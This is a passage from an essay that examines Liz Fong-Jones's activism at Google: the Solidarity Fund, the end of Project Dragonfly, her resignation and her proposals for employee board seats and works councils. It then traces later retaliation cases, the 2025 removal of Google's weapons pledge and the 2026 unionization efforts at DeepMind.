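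No strike over Dragonfly followed, and Fong-Jones left Google early in 2019. Coworker.org spent about a year working out how it could legally turn her idea into a fund for the wider industry, and incorporated the Solidarity Fund in 2020. She started the fund with $100,000 of her own money. Vanian (2022) reports in *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal* that she brought in Coworker.org because she didn't want to manage a large pool of money alone. The fund at first supported only Google employees, but she realized that many other people needed help.

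By January 2022 the fund had raised about $550,000 and given $2,500 each to 56 people, a total of $140,000. Much of the money came from tech workers, who gave between $2 and $10,000 at a time. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization set up by eBay's founder, gave $350,000 towards startup costs. If the total includes that gift, other donors, including Fong-Jones, gave about $200,000. Coworker.org also ran a separate fund for workers at Apple and Netflix, which had raised about $54,000 and given $45,000 to nine people.

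The Solidarity Fund differs from what she first proposed. Applicants must show that they are helping colleagues organize or campaigning for workers' rights, and a decision usually takes four to six weeks. This process suits someone like Jordan Flowers, an Amazon warehouse worker who used his grant to keep attending rallies while on disability leave. It would be too slow to support hundreds of engineers who suddenly walked out, and at $2,500 each, the entire $550,000 would cover 220 people. Employees of the games company Activision Blizzard came closer to her original idea in late 2021, when they collected over $370,000 for colleagues on a picket line.

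### What ended Dragonfly

Google's privacy staff seem to have done the most direct damage to the project. Engineers had been using data from 265.com, a Beijing-based website, to work out what the search engine should block. When members of the privacy team discovered that colleagues had kept this from them, they complained internally, and Google had to shut the data analysis down. Gallagher (2018), in *Google reportedly halts Chinese data collection program after ongoing pressure from employees*, reported on 17 December that the confrontation had "effectively ended" the project. The privacy reviewers had this effect by insisting on their role, which Fong-Jones's red line was meant to protect.

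But the project was already in trouble for reasons that had little to do with the staff. Google needed Beijing's approval, and managers had told the Dragonfly team that the main obstacle to launch was the US-China trade war, which had slowed the talks. In July 2018 the team was still preparing to launch between January and April 2019, or sooner. If the talks hadn't slowed, Google might have launched before the protests grew.

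After the press exposed the plan, political opposition made it even harder to carry out. Fourteen human rights groups condemned it, senators from both parties criticized it, and Vice President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it. The Intercept (2019) described employees and shareholders as part of an "unlikely alliance" with these critics. According to two people familiar with his thinking, Beaumont, who was in a good position to judge, feared that the disclosures had ruined the chance of a launch in the short term.

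The leak probably mattered most, because the political pressure and the mass protests followed from it. Staff protest added to the pressure, and the privacy team's complaint took away a tool the engineers needed. Any effect of the strike threat is much harder to find. The threat came when the project had been under attack for almost four months, less than three weeks before the report that Dragonfly had effectively ended.

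Google later said that it had "terminated" Dragonfly. In Amnesty International's *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China*, the researcher Joe Westby gave much of the credit to hundreds of Google employees, more than 70 human rights organizations and thousands of members of the public. Amnesty had itself campaigned against the project, so it had a reason to rate the campaign highly. Westby also pointed out that Google still refused to rule out similar work with China.

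## Why did she leave Google, and what did she think had to change?

When Fong-Jones resigned on 3 January 2019, Google had already backed down on Maven and apparently on Dragonfly. By then she objected more to who made the decisions than to any single project. In a tweet quoted by Packt Hub (2019), she called her departure "a reflection on what Google's become" and blamed a "lack of accountability and oversight" for poor working conditions for minorities.

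The organizers of the Google Walkout had asked for an employee representative on the board of directors, and Fong-Jones had said she would resign unless the company appointed one by 1 February. When she resigned, she offered to reconsider if Google agreed, but it didn't. Replacing one engineer is expensive, but it is much easier for a company than changing how it is governed. She gave up about half a million dollars in unvested stock.

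The tweet announcing her departure gave 25 February as her last day, but she left in January. She alleged that the human resources department had tried to push her out before her notice period ended, and filed a retaliation claim. Google investigated and called the allegations unfounded. She later accepted a stock grant worth about $100,000 to leave early and gave an equivalent amount to the strike fund.

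### What Google left out after the Walkout

The Walkout followed a New York Times report that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after an allegation of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Fong-Jones wrote that the news "utterly shattered employees' trust and goodwill in management," according to Business Insider India's *A prominent former Googler says she has 'grave concerns'* (2019).

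A week after the protest, Google promised more training, more openness about harassment investigations and an end to forced arbitration, which sends workers' complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Truthout called the arbitration change "a key win" but pointed out that Pichai had not addressed equal treatment for contract workers or the seat on the board. At first, the arbitration change covered sexual harassment but not other discrimination, and it left out temporary and contract staff.

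On 21 February 2019, about seven weeks after Fong-Jones resigned, Google said it would end forced arbitration for all its employees' disputes. If she thought management would concede nothing more, she was too pessimistic. But she was right that employees had no part in writing the company's rules, and the new arbitration policy didn't give them one.

### The essay of February 2019

She explained her reasons in an essay on Medium on 13 February. She had "grave concerns" about how Google made strategic decisions, and about "who is missing a seat at the bargaining table." She had used the phrase "grave concerns" a year earlier, when she warned colleagues about Maven.

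She said Google habitually ignored early warnings from its staff. Staff would object to a product, management would launch it anyway and then back down, and executives would ask the same staff to help repair the damage. Her main example was Google+, where the company eventually accepted the staff's objections.

Weston quotes Fong-Jones as writing that the harassment began with "concern trolling," hostile questions posed as sincere worries, and escalated until somebody leaked the names, photos and posts of LGBT+ employees to white supremacist sites. "Management silently tolerated it for fear of being labeled as partisan," she wrote. Employees who complained through official channels were "ignored, stonewalled, or even punished."

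Google's security staff took physical threats seriously and offered employees a night in a hotel after their personal details appeared online. In June 2018, after 2,600 employees had signed a petition that Fong-Jones helped to organize, the company published new rules on conduct in internal discussions, which she thought were too weak. Given these steps, "silently tolerated" goes a little far. Her complaint about the official channels holds up better, since the company didn't act on any of the complaints that she and other targets made about individual colleagues. They heard that the leaks might count as protected concerted activity, so the law that Fong-Jones had taught her colleagues to rely on may also have shielded some of the people harassing them.

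She also accused Google of having "misused its power to place profits above the well-being of people." She told Weston that things had "definitely gotten worse over time" because executives were paying more attention to short-term profits. That second claim is harder to check. Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, before most of the events she complained about, so its record was not spotless before Dragonfly. The differences by 2018 were that many more employees objected and that management hid the project from people whose job was to review it.

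According to Packt Hub's *I can no longer bail out a raft with a teaspoon*, she also wrote that Google had asked the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, to overturn a ruling that let employees organize on company email. This complaint got less attention, but it mattered to anyone hoping to repeat the Maven campaign, which had grown on Google's own systems. Without those systems, organizers would first have to find their colleagues' private email addresses.

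### What protest couldn't do

Fong-Jones compared her position to trying to "bail out a raft with a teaspoon" while the people steering punched holes in it. She was doing this on top of an engineering job, and she wrote that she could not keep burning herself out "pushing for change." Fried reported in *Longtime Google engineer known for speaking out about sexual harassment* that she had told Axios much the same in January.

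Burnout weakens the argument that engineers have leverage because they are expensive to replace. Executives are paid to negotiate with staff, while organizers do it in their spare time, and some receive threats for it. A company can lose every public argument for a year and still get its way if the organizers tire and leave. Google later returned to military AI, after most of the people who led the organizing in 2018 had left, which is at least consistent with this.

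Fear was another limit. She told Weston that when people don't feel safe objecting internally, as with Dragonfly, the company faces "a lot worse of a public backlash" than if it had dealt with the problem early. She meant this partly as advice to management. If objecting internally can cost people their jobs, some will go to a journalist first, so executives will get no early warning and the project will no longer be secret.

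Fong-Jones told Axios that colleagues who stayed at Google to work on these issues "should be applauded," and wrote that the company's labour movement was "larger and stronger than ever." She did not discourage people, including those from marginalized groups, from joining Google, but she wanted them to know what they were joining. She had also been talking to workers at Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon.

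Her own departure added to the "catastrophic loss of long-tenured employees" she warned of in the essay. Each experienced organizer who leaves makes the next campaign harder for those who remain. She seems to have thought that nobody should have to sustain a campaign indefinitely, which is one reason to want a permanent institution instead.

### A seat on the board

A week after the essay, she told The Washington Post that she supported an investor's proposal to put an employee on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. She called Google's response to the Walkout's request "completely inadequate" and said that employees had a perspective "not currently heard at the table."

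A director can question executives, read board papers and vote on the company's strategy. An employee director might have asked in 2017 why Google was planning a search engine for China, and could have recorded an objection before the launch date was set. A director may also be able to argue against changes to Google's rules on military work before they happen.

The board seat would give employees much less power over a particular contract. Boards don't normally approve individual sales, and Maven was a small one. If a contract reached the board, the employee would have one vote among about a dozen. Directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders, including confidentiality, so an employee who learned of a secret project in the boardroom could not simply warn colleagues. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of the shareholder votes, so the investor's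 proposal could not pass without them.

Google DeepMind's history raises a more general objection. Demis Hassabis once tried to separate the lab from Google under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis has since said that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch." In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner replies that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure, with less openness and more reasons to go along. This is a good argument against relying on Hassabis, but it doesn't show that a lone employee director would resist that pressure.

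### Works councils

In a June 2019 Bloomberg interview, Fong-Jones said the most important thing companies could do was involve employees in structural decisions, and gave European works councils as an example. She was talking about diversity and inclusion, so applying the idea to AI contracts extends what she said.

A works council is a body elected by employees that management must inform or consult on certain decisions. Works councils exist alongside trade unions, according to Eurofound's *Employee representation*, and EU law sets out rights to information and consultation at national and international level. The international version, a European Works Council, covers companies with at least 1,000 workers in the EU, including at least 150 in each of two member states, according to Agence Europe's *For Dennis Radtke, changes to come in business world*.

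The EU has strengthened these councils since Fong-Jones recommended them. CRF's *EWC Reform in Action* (2026) explains that under the revised rules, members will be able to give an opinion and get a reasoned written reply before management adopts a decision. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects this to slow decisions about where to close operations and where to fund research.

If Google had been required to consult such a council about Dragonfly, executives would have had to describe the project to people they didn't choose, wait for an opinion and answer it in writing. That is close to what Yonatan Zunger's privacy team tried to do, but the team relied on a company procedure that a manager could treat as a formality, while the council's right to be heard would come from law. Such a consultation would have suited Fong-Jones's preference for objecting early.

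But the council could not have stopped the project. Management has to reply to the council's opinion but can then do what it planned. The rules also cover only matters that affect workers in more than one member state. A large closure qualifies, but a sale of AI to the Pentagon may change nobody's job in Europe, so it might never reach the council. DeepMind's staff in London are not covered because Britain has left the EU, and Google's American employees have no equivalent right.

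Turner's 2026 proposal has some of the same strengths and weaknesses. He wrote a 25-page plan for a seven-seat review body that would advise Google's chief scientist and chief executive on sensitive government contracts. Two seats would go to the cloud division, which sells these contracts. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that they had. They would also have to give notice before dissolving it. Hassabis passed the plan to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they had not given him an assessment when Google signed its deal with the Pentagon. Fong-Jones wanted employees to choose their own representative, while Turner relied on the chief scientist to pick a good panel.

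### What happened to people who objected

Fong-Jones's last known statements about how Google should be run date from 2019. After that she spoke mostly about the Solidarity Fund, of which she became president, and she is not known to have commented publicly on Google's 2025 policy change or the DeepMind resignations. What she wrote can still be checked against later events.

More cases soon supported her claim that Google punished people for raising concerns, though Google disputed them. In April 2019 Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who had helped organize the Walkout, wrote that they and others were facing retaliation. Google told Fortune (2019) that it often reassigned people as its needs changed and that "there has been no retaliation here." Both women left that summer. In November Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken its data-security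 rules. A year later the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring and firing workers who organized.

More senior people told similar stories. Ross LaJeunesse, Google's head of international relations until 2019, says the company forced him out for objecting to work with the governments of China and Saudi Arabia. Google attributes his departure to a reorganization, according to Michigan Public (2021). Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on AI ethics, said Google fired her in 2020 after it rejected a paper she had co-written that questioned an AI technology behind its search engine. Google said she had resigned. Fortune (2020) reported that her colleagues accused Google of retaliation and asked for "swift and structural changes." Fong-Jones had asked for much the same.

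In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract with Israel. The firings are weaker evidence for her claim than the other cases, because she had written about people using official channels, and many employers would discipline staff for occupying an office. But they did show that Google, which had tolerated the Maven petition and the Walkout, would now dismiss a large group at once.

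Google may have had good reasons for some of these decisions, but employees wondering whether to speak up can't know its motives. They see only that several well-known critics are gone, which is enough to produce the fear Fong-Jones described. Protest could still work, however. In the same month that Whittaker and Stapleton complained, Google disbanded a new AI ethics council after employees objected to one of its members, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

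### The end of the weapons pledge

The best support for her diagnosis came on 4 February 2025, when Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI Principles, along with the rest of the section headed "Applications we will not pursue." Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership," according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

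The pledge had been the Maven campaign's most lasting gain. It held for more than six years, a long time for a voluntary rule, and helped keep Google out of at least one large military contract. But executives had written it and could withdraw it without asking anybody. Turner reports that Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles, and that the company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that a principle is "something you commit to in advance," so nobody can argue their way out of it later.

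Neither of Fong-Jones's remedies would probably have saved the pledge if management was determined to change it. An employee director could have voted against the change and lost, and a works council could at most have demanded an explanation. Either might have forced an open debate before February 2025, while the pledge was still in place. To keep the pledge against management's wishes, employees would have needed a binding agreement, such as a union contract, which Google had never offered.

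### Leaving and staying in 2026

Turner tried for months to prevent the Pentagon deal before he resigned. He was responsible for 8 of the 18 DeepMind signatures on the legal brief supporting Anthropic, and he persuaded Jeff Dean to sign it too. He thinks the brief made the Pentagon more wary of Google, and the New York Times reporting he cites supports this. At most, the brief delayed the deal. The contract stayed in force after he published his essay on 15 July.

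He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Dean had left by early August. Turner welcomed this because Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. If Dean did leave over the contract, he left after Google had signed it, when his threat to leave could no longer affect the decision.

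Sofia Liguori's resignation in October had a more visible effect, though not on the contract. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and grew uneasy as she learned about Project Nimbus. Biddle reported that she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human."

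She then told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for life, and that she had decided to ignore it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that other British employees checked their contracts and found similar clauses, and that dozens joined an internal discussion. An executive told staff that Google doesn't apply the restriction to former employees. The company also said it had recently removed the lifetime ban from new hires' contracts, but it left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

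"Recently" leaves open whether Google changed the contracts because of Liguori or had already done so. She at least deserves credit for the public argument and for showing colleagues that someone could break the clause openly. Current staff still have to trust an executive's assurance that Google won't enforce a term they signed, which is another concession that management can interpret or withdraw. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even after a worker has left, but not every criticism of an employer. The remaining risk bears directly on Fong-Jones's worry about fear, since a researcher who expects a lawsuit may keep quiet about a dangerous system.

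Some who stayed have sought more durable influence by unionizing. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind who took part in a vote backed a bid to unionize, according to Fortune (2026). The figure covers only union members, so it shows how united the organizers were but gives little indication of how many colleagues agreed with them. They wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military. They also demanded stronger protection for whistleblowers and a right to refuse work on moral grounds, Gizmodo reported.

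A right to refuse would help an individual engineer more than a seat on the board would. Someone like Liguori could keep her job without working on a military system, although it would be hard to say which work counts because Gemini is general-purpose. Engineers would also be less afraid to object. Google could still reassign the work to somebody willing, so the right would affect a contract only if many people used it.

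The vote did not end the Pentagon contract, win an agreement on any of these demands, or oblige Google to negotiate. In Britain a union must first be recognised, either by agreement with the employer or through a legal process, which secures bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. To bargain over military work, DeepMind's staff would need Google's consent or enough leverage to force Google to agree.
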